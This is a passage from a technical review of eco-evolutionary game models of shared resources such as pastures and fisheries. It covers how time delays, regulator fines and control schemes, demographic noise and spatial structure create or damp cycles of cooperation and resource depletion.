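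Higher rationality also creates a trap on bare ground. Once fewer than a quarter of the herders cooperate there, defection is the better choice. Herders who make many mistakes still cooperate often enough to lift the share back over a quarter, but more rational herders don't. Solving for the rest points on bare ground shows that the trap appears at a β of about 7.2, and that at β = 8 only about 3% of the herders in it cooperate. In Paarporn's simulations at β = 7.75, some starting points led to the limit cycle and others to the trap. At β = 8, only the trap remained. He conjectures that the cycle ends when it grows wide enough to touch the set of states that lead to the trap. He also did not prove that the cycles are stable.

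Exact optimisation leads to a worse outcome because each herder maximises only the current payoff, given what the others are doing. On a ruined pasture, nobody gains by being the first to cooperate, so the first cooperators are herders who make mistakes. This result depends on l0 being negative, and it assumes that herders don't plan ahead for the grass to recover.

### Acting on old news

A fisher who spares young fish today may see no difference in the catch for years. With a delay like this, the resource doesn't respond at all at first and then responds in full, whereas a slow resource starts responding immediately, but weakly.

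The effect is easy to see in the earlier model of a resource that grows or decays on its own, with l0 = 1, f0 = 3, l1 = 2 and f1 = 1. At ε = 0.2 its swings shrink to 35% of their size on each circuit. Now let the resource respond to what users did τ time units ago. For small deviations u in x and v in n,

du/dt = au − bv

dv/dt = ε[u(t−τ) − v]

with a = 0.065 and b = 0.911 as before. A solution proportional to e^(λt) has to satisfy

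(λ − a)(λ + ε) + bε·e^(−λτ) = 0

If the delay is short, e^(−λτ) is approximately 1 − λτ, and the condition becomes

λ² + (ε − a − bετ)λ + ε(b − a) = 0

The coefficient of λ is the damping. The swings die out if it is positive and grow if it is negative. The delay reduces it by bετ because the resource responds to past use. Even after users begin to hold back, the resource keeps deteriorating in response to their earlier overuse and overshoots.

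The exact equation has purely imaginary roots at τ = 0.75. Each oscillation then takes about 16 time units, so a delay of about a twentieth of the period is enough to cancel the damping.

The lag could also be on the users' side. If the resource responds at once but users learn about its condition σ time units later, the exponent contains σ instead of τ. If both lags are present, it contains τ + σ, so the stability of the equilibrium depends on the total delay and not on how it is divided. For example, half a year for fish to mature plus half a year to publish the stock survey is as destabilising as a full year of either.

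Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperator driven oscillation in a time-delayed feedback-evolving game*, analysed a full model with a delay on the resource side. Every user harvests in proportion to the stock. Cooperators put a share z of their harvest back, and defectors risk a fine. If s is the stock as a fraction of its maximum, h is the harvest a user would take from a full stock, and φ is the expected fine, then

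dx/dt = x(1−x)(φ − zhs)

ds/dt = rs(1−s) − H[s − z·x(t−τ)·s(t−τ)]

where r is the growth rate and H the rate at which all users together draw down the stock. Putting back a fixed share costs more when the stock is high, so defection pays in plenty and cooperation pays in scarcity. The advantage φ − zhs doesn't depend on x, which means that following and leading pay the same. As in the simple fishery, the system can't sustain small swings without a delay.

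A delay can produce cycles. Yan and colleagues showed that they arise through a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, so the cycle is stable. This requires a stock that grows fast enough to survive and a fine at which cooperators and defectors coexist. In their numerical example, the critical delay is 58.3 time units. The stock and the share of cooperators settle down at a delay of τ = 50 but keep oscillating at τ = 59.

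In another version, where cooperators put back a fixed amount instead of a share, the delay made no difference to the outcome. The advantage of cooperating no longer depended on the stock, so users had no reason to react to its condition.

A delay can even cause cycles when there is no separate resource. The argument that one variable can't oscillate assumed that dx/dt depends only on the present value of x. Quetti, Civilini and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, let the payoffs depend on the share of cooperators τ time units earlier. In a simple case, cooperation earns 1 more than defection if nobody was cooperating at that time and 1 less if everybody was:

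dx/dt = x(1−x)[1 − 2x(t−τ)]

Without a delay, the system settles with half the population cooperating. With a delay τ, a small deviation u from that point follows du/dt = −u(t−τ)/2, and it stops shrinking when τ reaches π (about 3.1) time units. At that delay, each full cycle lasts 4τ. Quetti and colleagues found sustained oscillations beyond the critical delay.

Delays can produce cycles even when the payoffs are fixed. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) proves that a mixed population playing such a game can enter a stable limit cycle when the delays are uncertain and their mean is long enough. Recurrent swings in cooperation are therefore weak evidence of environmental feedback unless someone has also measured the resource.

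The effect of a delay can also depend on which interactions are delayed. *Time delays shape the eco-evolutionary dynamics of cooperation* (Roy, Nag Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which delays within the same strategy made the population oscillate, while delays between different strategies changed only the speed of convergence. The paper's own model has cooperators, defectors, punishers and free space. Without a delay, one example settles at 27% cooperators, 41% punishers and 20% defectors. With a delay of 1.5, the three shares swing widely, but they sometimes add up to more than 100% of the available space, which is impossible. This run is therefore not good evidence of a real cycle.

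Longer delays do not always produce more cycling. *Stability and bifurcation analysis* (2022) studies a game between nitrogen-fixing and non-fixing plants with two separate delays. It finds a Hopf bifurcation, but also that nitrogen fixation becomes the dominant strategy when both delays are long enough.

### Partners who meet again

In the models so far, each user either cooperates or defects regardless of what the partner does. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) pair players for many rounds and let them react to each other. A player cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated in the last round and with probability q if the partner defected.

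The method, adaptive dynamics, assumes that mutants are rare and nearly identical to everyone else. At any moment the whole population shares one strategy. A mutant with slightly different p and q appears and either dies out or takes over before the next mutant arrives. The shared strategy creeps in the direction that would benefit a mutant:

dp/dt = q·W·F(p, q, n)

dq/dt = (1−p)·W·F(p, q, n)

dn/dt = n(1−n)(p + q − 1)

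W is a positive factor that depends on p − q, and F combines the payoffs at the current state of the resource. With θ = 1 in the resource equation, the resource holds steady when p + q = 1, which is when players cooperate in half of all rounds.

If players ignore their partner's last move, p and q both equal a single probability x, and the first equation reduces to

dx/dt = πC − πD

This is the replicator equation without the factor x(1−x). Without that factor, a population in which everyone always cooperates doesn't have to wait for a few surviving defectors to multiply, because a mutant that cooperates slightly less often can start the change at once. In the earlier example with very slow grass, the herders would switch to defection as soon as n reached 3/4, and back to cooperation as soon as it reached 1/2. Mandal and colleagues report that stable limit cycles replace the widening swings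 in this case.

When players do react to each other, the interior equilibrium loses stability when

(f0 − l0)(1−n) + (f1 − l1)n > 0

This is again the requirement that following outweighs leading, evaluated at the resource's equilibrium level. In the numerical example, f0 = 0.6 and l1 = f1 = 0.5, and the reward for cooperating with a defector on a depleted resource sets l0. With a reward of 1.6, l0 is 0.6 and the system is exactly at the threshold. With larger rewards, the system settles at equilibrium. A reward of 1.5 lowers l0 to 0.5, and the simulated strategies and resource oscillate, with paths from two starting points approaching a closed loop.

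That loop probably stays bounded because p and q cannot go below 0 or above 1, rather than because of the payoffs. The equations keep (1−p)² + q² constant, so every path stays at a fixed distance from tit-for-tat, the strategy p = 1 and q = 0 that copies the partner's last move. The two simulated paths start at different distances, 1.15 and 1.17, so they can end on the same loop only if p or q reaches 0 or 1 along the way. With these payoffs, the swings at any fixed distance also keep growing.

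The outcome also depends on where evolution starts. The resource can recover completely if evolution starts from strategies close to tit-for-tat, even if defection is the better choice in any single round. In the Weitz model, the resource never recovers completely if defection dominates when the resource is full.

This model applies only to resources that change about as slowly as the strategies evolve. Each swing consists of many successive takeovers by mutant strategies, and grass that regrows in a season would reach its new level long before the next mutant appeared.

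The table sets the rules side by side. "Growth factor" means the tanh expression above.

| Rule | Long-run behaviour | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, Weitz environment | swings widen towards the edge | all four incentives positive, ρ > 1 |
| Replicator equation with mutation | stable limit cycle | ρ > 1, mutation rate above zero but below the threshold |
| Copying that levels off | stable limit cycle | ρ > 1, growth factor below 1 |
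| Copying that levels off | steady mixture or widening swings, depending on the start | ρ < 1, growth factor above 1 |
| Logit learning, with Paarporn's payoffs | bare ground, then steady grass, then a limit cycle, then bare ground again | rising β, with changes at 0.365, 5.68 and 7.84 |
| Delayed response of the resource or its users | stable limit cycle in the model of Yan and colleagues | total delay above a critical value, both strategies coexist |
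| Delayed payoffs with no separate resource | sustained oscillation | delay above a critical value, each strategy favoured when it was rare |
| Adaptive dynamics with repeated partners | oscillation in simulations | following outweighs leading at equilibrium, rare mutants, slow resource |

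## What punishment and other incentives do to the cycles in models

Most of the models so far include no regulator. A regulator might fine overuse, reward restraint or publicise the state of the resource, and each measure changes a term in the equations. The change can damp a cycle or move the point it circles, but it can also start a cycle in a system that would otherwise have reached a steady state.

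### Fines on a stock that regrows

Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, model a stock from which each user may legally take a share in proportion to its size. If s is the stock as a fraction of its maximum, cooperators take the legal amount, hs, and defectors take a fraction α more. Inspectors catch a defector with probability p per unit of time and impose a fine β, so the expected fine is φ = pβ. The equations are

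dx/dt = x(1−x)(φ − αhs)

ds/dt = rs(1−s) − Hs[1 + α(1−x)]

where r is the stock's growth rate and H is the rate at which legal harvests alone draw it down.

Defection pays when the extra catch, αhs, is worth more than the expected fine. While both strategies are present, the stock therefore settles at φ/(αh), and doubling the fine doubles the stock. This stops once everyone cooperates, which happens when

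φ > αh(1 − H/r)

The stock is then 1 − H/r, and higher fines do not increase it further. The table uses the paper's parameter values (h = H = α = 0.5), and its outcomes follow from the equations.

| Growth rate r | Expected fine φ | Cooperators | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 61% | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.25 |
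| 1.0 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.50 |

In the top row, everyone obeys the law and the stock still disappears, because legal harvests remove half of it per unit of time and it can regrow by at most 30%. Fines can't help when there are no defectors left to punish, so the regulator has to lower the legal harvest. If h falls from 0.5 to 0.2, H also falls to 0.2, and the stock settles at a third of its maximum with an expected fine of only 0.034. At the other extreme, a stock that grows faster than H(1+α) survives without any fines.

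None of these fines produces a lasting cycle. As in the simple fishery, the advantage of cooperating doesn't depend on x, and the stock's own growth damps the swings.

A weak fine damps the swings slowly, though. They shrink at the rate rs/2, which is low because a weak fine leaves little stock. With r = 0.6 and φ = 0.001, a small swing takes about 825 time units and ends at 37% of its original size. With φ = 0.025, the system approaches equilibrium without oscillating.

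### A fishery with predators

The result changes if predators also eat the fish. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* (Sarkar, 2023) adds predators to the same two equations. They remove 0.5m²/(1+m²) per unit of time, where m is the stock size, which has a maximum of 1,000. Once m is above 1, each fish is less likely to be eaten as the stock grows, so growth reinforces itself.

Sarkar's simulations with r = 0.8, H = 0.5 and α = 0.7 oscillate persistently when the inspection probability and the fine are both 0.1. Raising the fine to 0.5 ends the oscillation, and the system settles with about 48% of users cooperating and a stock of 143. If the inspection probability is also raised to 0.5, everyone cooperates and the stock is about 373.

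The published equations for the weakly policed fishery have a stable equilibrium at a stock of 29 with 26% cooperators. Predation cancels about three quarters of the damping there, but small swings still shrink by almost half on each cycle. Sarkar's report that the fishery ends up on a closed orbit from any starting point therefore can't be right for these equations.

Large swings can persist because the stock gets trapped at a low level. When m is 1, predators take a quarter of the stock per unit of time, and the stock can grow only if at least 86% of users cooperate. With an expected fine of 0.01, cooperators need about 400 time units to grow from 10% to 86% of users. The stock then recovers quickly and defectors take over again. Two identical fisheries under the same weak fine could therefore behave differently depending on where they started, with one settling down and the other cycling.

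### Fining in scarcity or in plenty

In *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback*, Cao, Hua and Liu (2026) ask when a regulator should punish defectors. They use the Weitz environment with a prisoner's dilemma whether the pasture is bare or full, so without fines it collapses. The regulator charges each defector a fine F, scaled either by n, which makes it larger when grass is plentiful, or by 1−n, which makes it larger when grass is scarce.

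A fine of F imposed when grass is plentiful reduces l1 and f1 by F. If F exceeds l1, full grass with everyone cooperating becomes stable. But l0 is still negative, so bare ground with everyone defecting is also stable, and the interior equilibrium is a saddle. There are no cycles, and the outcome depends on the starting state. In one simulation, a pasture that started with 90% cooperators and n = 0.7 filled with grass, while one that started with 35% cooperators and n = 0.3 collapsed.

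A fine in scarcity raises l0 and f0 by F. It can rescue a pasture from any starting point inside the square, but it can also set off widening swings. Two of the paper's examples, both with θ = 0.2, respond to higher fines in opposite ways:

| | Pasture A | Pasture B |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives on bare ground without the fine | l0 = −1.5, f0 = −1 | l0 = −0.5, f0 = −1.5 |
| Incentives on full grass | l1 = 1.5, f1 = 1 | l1 = 1, f1 = 1.5 |
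| Bare ground | F below 1.5 | F below 1.33 |
| Steady mixture with some grass | F above 2.5 | F between 1.33 and 3.5 |
| Neutral orbits | F = 2.5 exactly | F = 3.5 exactly |
| Expanding heteroclinic cycle | F between 1.5 and 2.5 | F above 3.5 |

The follow-to-lead ratio, ρ, explains the difference. Since the fine adds the same amount to l0 and f0, a very large fine makes them almost equal, and ρ approaches f1/l1, which is 0.67 in pasture A and 1.5 in pasture B. A fine of 4 therefore steadies A and destabilises B, while a fine of 2 does the reverse. If following outweighs leading in both states, no fine charged during scarcity produces a steady mixture. If leading outweighs following in both, every fine high enough to bring back some grass produces one.

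Cao and colleagues conclude that regulators should punish while the resource is still in good condition. This is sound advice for a pasture that starts out well, but a fine charged only when the resource is plentiful does almost nothing for a pasture that has already collapsed. A regulator could also charge the fine in both states. A fine of 1.6 would exceed every temptation to defect in either pasture, so cooperation would always have the higher payoff and both pastures would fill up. The model leaves out the cost of inspecting and collecting, which might be a reason not to charge the fine in both states.

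### Making a chosen curve attracting

A fixed fine changes the payoffs once. Wang, Zheng and Fu (2020), in *Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control*, instead adjust a payoff continuously, according to how the two strategies are doing. Their users play in groups of four. Each cooperator pays 1 into a common pot, and the pot is worth more to cooperators, whose multiplier is y, than to defectors, whose multiplier is 1.5. The average payoffs are

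πC = (1+3x)y/4 − 1

πD = 1.125x

They are equal on the curve y = 1.5 + 2.5/(3x+1). One of the control laws in the paper is

dy/dt = −2(y−1.5)(3.5−y)(πC−πD)(2πC−πD)

Both dx/dt and dy/dt have the payoff gap, πC − πD, as a factor, so every point on the curve where the gap is zero is a rest point. If cooperators earn slightly more than defectors, their share grows, which widens the gap, while the control law lowers y, which narrows it. The curve attracts nearby paths if the narrowing effect is stronger.

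At x = 0.5 and y = 2.5, the spread of cooperators widens a small gap between the path and the curve at a proportional rate of 0.19, while the control narrows it at 0.70, so the path returns to the curve. At x = 0.1, the rates are 0.13 and 0.01, so the path moves away. The curve attracts nearby paths where x is above 0.25 and repels them where x is below 0.25.

To reach a target, Wang and colleagues let the state settle on the curve, shift y by up to 0.01 and switch to a different control law. From x = 0.2 and y = 1.6, two laws in succession bring the system to full cooperation at y = 2.5, where it stays. Three laws bring it to x = 0.5 and y = 2, but defection has the higher payoff there, so the share of cooperators would keep falling unless something else held it in place.

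The method fails if there are too few cooperators at the start, because the path then never reaches the curve. Since every point on the curve is a rest point, the state does not return after a disturbance moves it along the curve, and enough such disturbances could push the state below x = 0.25.

### Switching games to keep a population moving

Shu and Fu (2022), in *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Bimatrix Games*, use control for the opposite purpose, to sustain an oscillation. Their simplest example alternates between two games:

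dx/dt = x(1−x)(3x−1)

dx/dt = x(1−x)(3x−2)

In either game alone, cooperation takes over if its share of the population, x, starts above a threshold, and dies out if it starts below. The threshold is 1/3 in one game and 2/3 in the other, so between these values x rises in the first game and falls in the second. A regulator who switches games every 1.48 time units can keep x moving between 5/12 and 7/12 forever. A single variable can cycle here because the regulator changes its equation on a fixed schedule.

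But switching by the clock requires perfect timing, because an error in x triples during each half of the cycle and so grows ninefold per circuit. If x starts at 0.418 instead of 0.417, cooperation leaves the trap within three circuits and one strategy disappears. Switching whenever x reaches 5/12 or 7/12 avoids this, because each switch removes the error, but the regulator then has to monitor x. A version with two populations is harder to run by the clock, since Shu and Fu use four different intervals (6.15, 8.35, 4 and 2 time units) to keep one path in its trap.

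### What a regulator has to measure

Setting a fixed fine in the Chen and Szolnoki model requires estimating how fast the stock grows compared with the legal harvest and how much a defector gains. The scarcity fine requires more information, because a regulator who knows only that defection is advantageous can't tell pasture A from pasture B. Steering requires up-to-date measurements of both payoffs.

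A fine's damping effect can disappear if users act on old information about the stock. In the Chen and Szolnoki model with r = 0.6 and φ = 0.001, small swings stop shrinking when that information is 41 time units old, about 5% of a cycle. With φ = 0.025, the critical lag rises to 99 time units because the higher fine leaves more stock, which strengthens the damping.

The Weitz environment is less forgiving. Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, let herders respond to public opinion about the grass, o, which trails its true condition:

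do/dt = −γ(o − n)

Their example has l0 = 1, f0 = 1.5, l1 = 3, f1 = 1 and θ = 0.5, so ρ is 0.5 and the pasture settles to an equilibrium if herders know the true value of n. With γ = 0.5, that equilibrium is unstable. Linearising the three equations shows that it is stable only if γ is above about 3. The average lag must therefore be less than a third of a time unit, while a cycle takes about 12 time units.

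The same paper shows how a regulator with good information can cause cycles by choosing the wrong goal. The regulator can raise or lower R0 by up to 1 and wants to maximise the total of n² over 100 time units. Any constant adjustment would leave ρ below 1, so the pasture would settle. The computed policy instead switches between the two extremes. It rewards cooperation for roughly as long as the grass is improving and penalises it while the grass declines. This timing reinforces the oscillation, and the pasture repeatedly collapses.

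This policy scores 30, compared with about 21 for a constant reward of 1. That doesn't establish Paarporn and colleagues' claim that the oscillation maximises the accumulated resource, because the score squares n, which favours extremes. A pasture that is always half full scores 0.25 per time unit, while one that is full half the time and bare the other half scores 0.5. A score of 30 could come from an average n anywhere from 0.30 to 0.55, which could be above or below the steady 0.46 under the constant reward.

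The best policy also depends on the length of the plan. When using propaganda lowers the regulator's score only slightly, the best policy over 50 time units is to convince herders at the outset that the grass is in terrible condition. They hold back, and the grass stays nearly full until the plan ends. It then collapses, but this doesn't affect the regulator's score, which covers only those 50 time units.

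### Whether damping a cycle is worth it

In the Weitz environment, ending a neutral cycle does not raise the average payoff, because the average over a closed orbit equals the equilibrium value, as it does for x and n. After each circuit, ln(1−n) and ln(1−x) return to their starting values, so their rates of change average zero. The rate for ln(1−n) is −εn[(1+θ)x − 1], so the average of xn is the equilibrium x times the average of n. The rate for ln(1−x) is −x(πC − πD), so x(πC − πD) averages zero. The population's mean payoff at any moment is πD + x(πC − πD), so its average over the orbit is the average of πD. This equals the equilibrium value because πD is linear in x, n and xn.

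In Pasture A with a fine of 2.5, for example, n is 0.5 at equilibrium and a herder earns 2.96 per time unit. From a start at x = 0.35 and n = 0.3, n swings between 0.15 and 0.85 forever, but herders still average 2.96. The case for damping this cycle rests on the low points, which would matter to a herder who can't save from good years for bad ones and to anyone who thinks real grass might not recover from 0.15.

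With a stock that regrows by itself, cycles also reduce the catch. In the Chen and Szolnoki model, the stock keeps swinging if users' information is old enough. Its average is still φ/(αh), but the average catch has to equal the average regrowth, rs(1−s), which is lower than at equilibrium by r times the variance of s. With r = 1 and an expected fine of 0.1, a steady stock of 0.4 yields 0.24 per time unit. If the stock instead swings smoothly between 0.2 and 0.6, the average yield is 0.22, about 8% less, and the stock repeatedly falls to half its steady level.

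## Simulations of finite, noisy and spatial populations

In the equations, a strategy can fall to 3 users in 10³³ and still recover, and everyone interacts with everyone else and shares one resource. Real populations are finite, so the last cooperator may leave no successor, and most herders share grass only with their neighbours. Simulations that follow each individual can include both of these features. In such simulations, the widest cycles end when one strategy dies out, and small random swings continue around equilibria that are steady in the equations. Large populations can also break up into patches that cycle out of step with one another.

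### One birth at a time

Lin and Weitz (2019) built an individual-based version of the Weitz model in *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*. Each event involves three individuals picked at random. The first plays against the second and reproduces at a rate equal to its payoff. Its offspring has the same strategy and replaces the third.

Four kinds of event change the number of cooperators:

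| Parent | Opponent | Replaced | Rate | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | cooperator | defector | x²(1−x)R | +1 |
| cooperator | defector | defector | x(1−x)²S | +1 |
| defector | cooperator | cooperator | x²(1−x)T | −1 |
| defector | defector | cooperator | x(1−x)²P | −1 |

The gains minus the losses equal x(1−x)[(R−T)x + (S−P)(1−x)], which is the replicator equation with the payoffs for the current state of the resource. This holds on average in large populations. With 10,000 individuals, the simulations broadly matched the equations in all seven payoff regions that Lin and Weitz distinguish.

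In many spatial games, the offspring replaces the opponent rather than a third individual. Under that rule, the numbers of cooperators and defectors change only when a cooperator meets a defector, so R and P drop out and dx/dt becomes x(1−x)(S−T). In the running example, S − T is −2 on bare ground and −5 on full grass, so cooperators would always die out.

### When the last cooperator dies

If a finite population loses all its cooperators or all its defectors, reproduction can't bring them back, so a path that follows the edge of the square can't keep going. Lin and Weitz's simulations of widening swings end when chance removes one of the strategies.

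A larger population delays the loss of cooperators surprisingly little. In the earlier example with ρ = 3, cooperators decline at a rate of 0.25 while the grass is full. They fall from half of the population to a single individual in about 34 time units in a population of 10,000, and in about 52 in a population of a million. On late circuits, each stay near a corner is three times as long as the one before, so the lowest share of cooperators is the cube of the previous lowest share. If a population of 10,000 is just large enough for cooperators to survive one circuit, it would take a population of about a trillion for them to survive the next.

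Losing a strategy isn't always bad for the pasture. If defectors die out, the pasture fills up and stays full, but if cooperators die out, the remaining defectors strip the grass for good. In the same example, suppose cooperators have just recovered from a low of 1%. Integrating the equations shows that defectors next fall to a few in a million, so in a population of 10,000 they would almost certainly die out. If defectors have instead just recovered from a low of 1%, cooperators next fall to roughly one in 10,000. That is about one individual in this population, so chance determines whether the pasture recovers or is stripped for good.

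Mutants or migrants can restart the cycle, but not reliably. Under the three-individual rule, a lone cooperator on bare ground reproduces at rate S0 = 1 and is replaced at rate P0 = 0.75, so its line dies out three times out of four. If one cooperator arrived every 100 time units, the ground would stay bare for about 400 time units on average before a line survived.

### Swings that chance keeps going

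Neutral orbits don't survive in a finite population. Every birth moves the population slightly off its orbit, and nothing brings it back. In Lin and Weitz's simulations of this case, some runs kept oscillating with swings of varying size, while others drifted to the edge of the state space and stopped.

The rate of drift follows from the rates of the four events. Near the equilibrium of the running example, births and replacements add about 0.74/N per time unit to the variance of x, where N is the population size. A population of 10,000 that starts at equilibrium will typically have swings of about 5 percentage points after one circuit and 15 after ten. A population a hundred times larger would take a hundred times as long to drift as far. Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, but it increases the noise by speeding up the turnover of individuals.

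Chance can also produce apparent cycles where the equations predict none. In the earlier example of a pasture that settles down (ρ = 0.53), random births in a finite population keep starting new swings. The linearised equations give a lasting standard deviation in the share of cooperators of about 2 percentage points with 10,000 herders and 6 with 1,000. The swings are irregular but recur roughly every 30 time units, so a short record from a small community could easily be mistaken for a limit cycle. This effect is the resonant amplification of demographic noise, after which Caruso and colleagues named their paper on harvesting.

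In *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, Wang, Li and Liu (2025) derive the size of random fluctuations when the total population can also change. In their model, crowding lowers everyone's payoff, and births and deaths happen independently. They separate the average behaviour from the noise by assuming that the carrying capacity is large. If the average behaviour has a stable equilibrium, the number of individuals with each strategy fluctuates around it with a variance proportional to the carrying capacity.

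The noise therefore shrinks relative to the population as the population grows. In their example, the carrying capacity is 10,000 and each strategy settles at about 3,000 individuals. The formulas give a standard deviation of about 30, or 1% of that number. With a capacity of a million, the standard deviation would be about 300, or 0.1%. Simulations confirmed this scaling. The result suggests that noise matters little in large populations near a stable equilibrium, but it doesn't cover cycles or populations small enough for extinction to be likely.

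### Random changes in access to the resource

Chance also affects the resource. The same amount can be easier to use in one week than in another, for example because water temperature changes how readily reef fish enter traps. In the study of fluctuating availability mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues let users respond to n + kξ instead of n, where ξ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and k is the noise level. Although this noise makes the resource seem richer as often as poorer, it changes the long-run outcome.

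The reason lies in the rule for births. An individual with payoff π becomes the next parent with probability proportional to e^(sπ), where s is the intensity of selection. The chance that the next parent is a cooperator is then

xe^(sΔ) / [xe^(sΔ) + 1 − x], where Δ = πC − πD

In the running example, raising P1 from 1 to 2 makes ρ = 2. Suppose that 80% of the population cooperate, the payoffs are equal on average, s = 0.1 and k = 0.9. When ξ = 1, the resource seems richer, and the chance that the next parent is a cooperator falls from 80% to 74.0%. When ξ = −1, the chance rises to 84.9%. The average is 79.4%, so equal and opposite values of ξ leave cooperators slightly worse off.

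The probability can't exceed 100%, so it has less room to rise than to fall. If cooperators are in the minority, the curve bends the other way and the noise helps them. Noise therefore favours whichever strategy is less common. For weak selection, the effect adds one term to the replicator equation:

dx/dt = sx(1−x)[πC − πD + sk²(½ − x)D²]

D is the change in a cooperator's advantage as the resource goes from empty to full. With these payoffs, D equals −(3+x). The extra term comes from averaging over the noise, so the equation contains no randomness.

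If θ = 2, the equilibrium is at x = 1/3. Without noise, a small surplus of cooperators increases their own advantage, because following outweighs leading. The slope of the bracket with respect to x at equilibrium is

0.6 − 10.6sk²

Self-reinforcement widens the swings, while noise damps them. The two effects cancel when sk² is about 0.057, which corresponds to k = 0.75 when s = 0.1. For larger k, the equilibrium is stable and the resource settles a little above 0.43.

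The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the heteroclinic cycle shows that the edge of the square stops attracting at a lower noise level, about 0.69. There are therefore three ranges for s = 0.1 and θ = 2:

| Noise level k | Equilibrium | Edge of the square | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.69 | repels | attracts | widening swings |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | repels | repels | limit cycle |
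| above 0.75 | attracts | repels | steady mixture |

The first Lyapunov coefficient is negative, so the cycle that appears just below a noise level of 0.75 is stable. Numerical integration produced limit cycles at 0.72 and 0.74 and a steady mixture at 1.0.

These fluctuations are very large for a resource that runs from 0 to 1. At the threshold, n + kξ is below zero or above one about half the time. Stronger selection would lower the threshold, but the equation was derived for weak selection. Noise can also have the opposite effect. With the mirrored payoffs that produce neutral orbits, noise always damps the swings if θ is between 1/3 and 3. If θ = 10, it widens them when T − R is more than about 4.1 times P − S.

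### What the noisy simulations can and can't show

Chen and colleagues also simulated 40,000 individuals. Everyone plays everyone else, then one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces another individual. The resource then changes slightly, and the simulation draws a new value of ξ. If only one strategy is left, one mutant with the other strategy appears. The resource always stays between 10⁻⁷ and 1 − 10⁻⁷.

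Higher noise levels made the swings smaller for all three sets of payoffs. For ρ = 2, 200,000 trials at each noise level also measured how the population responds to a small surplus of cooperators. The response changed from reinforcing to damping close to the predicted threshold, which is good evidence that the mechanism works in a population of individuals. However, these simulations used θ = 1, where the predicted threshold is 0.68, so only the equation supports the prediction for θ = 2.

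The simulations can't distinguish a limit cycle from a heteroclinic cycle. Returning mutants keep each strategy's share from falling below one in 40,000, and the lower cutoff limits how far the grass can decline. At the recovery rate in these runs, grass takes at most about 1,600 time units to grow back to half full. Swings that would widen forever in the equations therefore level off, as they would on a limit cycle.

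The noise also changes with every birth, 40,000 times per time unit. A drought that lasts a generation would push the whole population in one direction, and its effect could be quite different from the average the equation describes.

### Fronts, clusters and local grass

To model space, Lin and Weitz put 10,000 individuals on a 100 by 100 grid, where each site has its own patch of grass. Each individual plays against one of its four nearest neighbours, and its offspring take over neighbouring sites. Depending on the version, the grass stays where it is, spreads gradually to adjacent sites or mixes instantly across the grid.

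In their main example, l0 = −0.5 and f0 = 1.5, so the game on bare ground is a stag hunt. The equations predict permanent collapse from any starting point inside the square. On the grid, the outcome depends on how the grass moves:

| Movement of grass | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | a ring of cooperators spreads outward and leaves patches of good grass, which defectors then invade |
| Gradual | small clusters of cooperators move around and divide, with defectors following them |
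| Instant | one large cluster grows and shrinks, more widely each time, until cooperators die out |

A lone cooperator on bare ground loses 0.5 by cooperating. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster, where half of its neighbors cooperate, gains 0.5 on average because the incentive to follow partly applies. Cooperation can therefore spread outward from a cluster even where a single cooperator could not have started it.

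Space doesn't always help, because if bare ground produces a snowdrift game instead, the grass can recover under fewer payoffs on the grid than in a mixed population. Lin and Weitz also count a pasture as saved unless it ends up bare or swings across more than 98% of the possible range, so many of the "averted" tragedies could still involve large cycles. They saw persistent full-size oscillations only when the grass mixed instantly. When grass stays in place, patches can go through booms and busts at different times, so the regional average might look steady while every herder experiences a cycle.

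Chen, Guan and Wu (2025), in *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback*, found that how fast a local resource changes can determine whether a whole grid of 160,000 sites oscillates. Half of the resource a user depends on is at the user's own site, and an eighth is at each of the four neighbouring sites. Users nearly always choose the strategy with the higher current payoff. If g neighbours cooperate, cooperation has the higher payoff when the available resource is below g/8, so the threshold is 1/2 with four cooperating neighbours but only 1/8 with one.

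With θ = 2 and a resource update rate of 0.005 per round, the grid oscillates for as long as the simulation runs. At 0.016, spiral patterns form and break up into clusters, and the grid-wide total stabilizes. At 0.04, this happens sooner and the clusters are smaller. The clusters keep moving because cooperators spread where the resource is poor and defectors spread where it is rich, but these local changes cancel out across the grid.

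Part of this effect does not depend on space. A user who finds a rich site switches to defection and begins to use it up in the same step, which damps the swings much as natural decay does. Equations for the same users without fixed neighbours also settle down when the resource responds quickly, but only at a higher speed than on the grid, a difference explained by the clusters. At θ = 0.1, the grid settles down but the equations never do. Close to the critical speed, some runs with identical settings reached a steady state while others kept oscillating.

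### Room to die out and return

A slow resource can be the stabilising one when the whole grid shares it. Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback*, added empty sites to the grid, so the population can shrink and recover. The payoffs are those of a fixed prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 0.3 and gives the neighbour 1. The resource affects survival instead. When the simulation picks an occupied site, the occupant dies with probability

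1/(1 + ne^(10π))

where π is its average payoff from its four neighbours. On a full resource, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators dies about 0.1% of the time, and a defector surrounded by defectors dies half of the time. If the resource is completely depleted, everyone picked dies.

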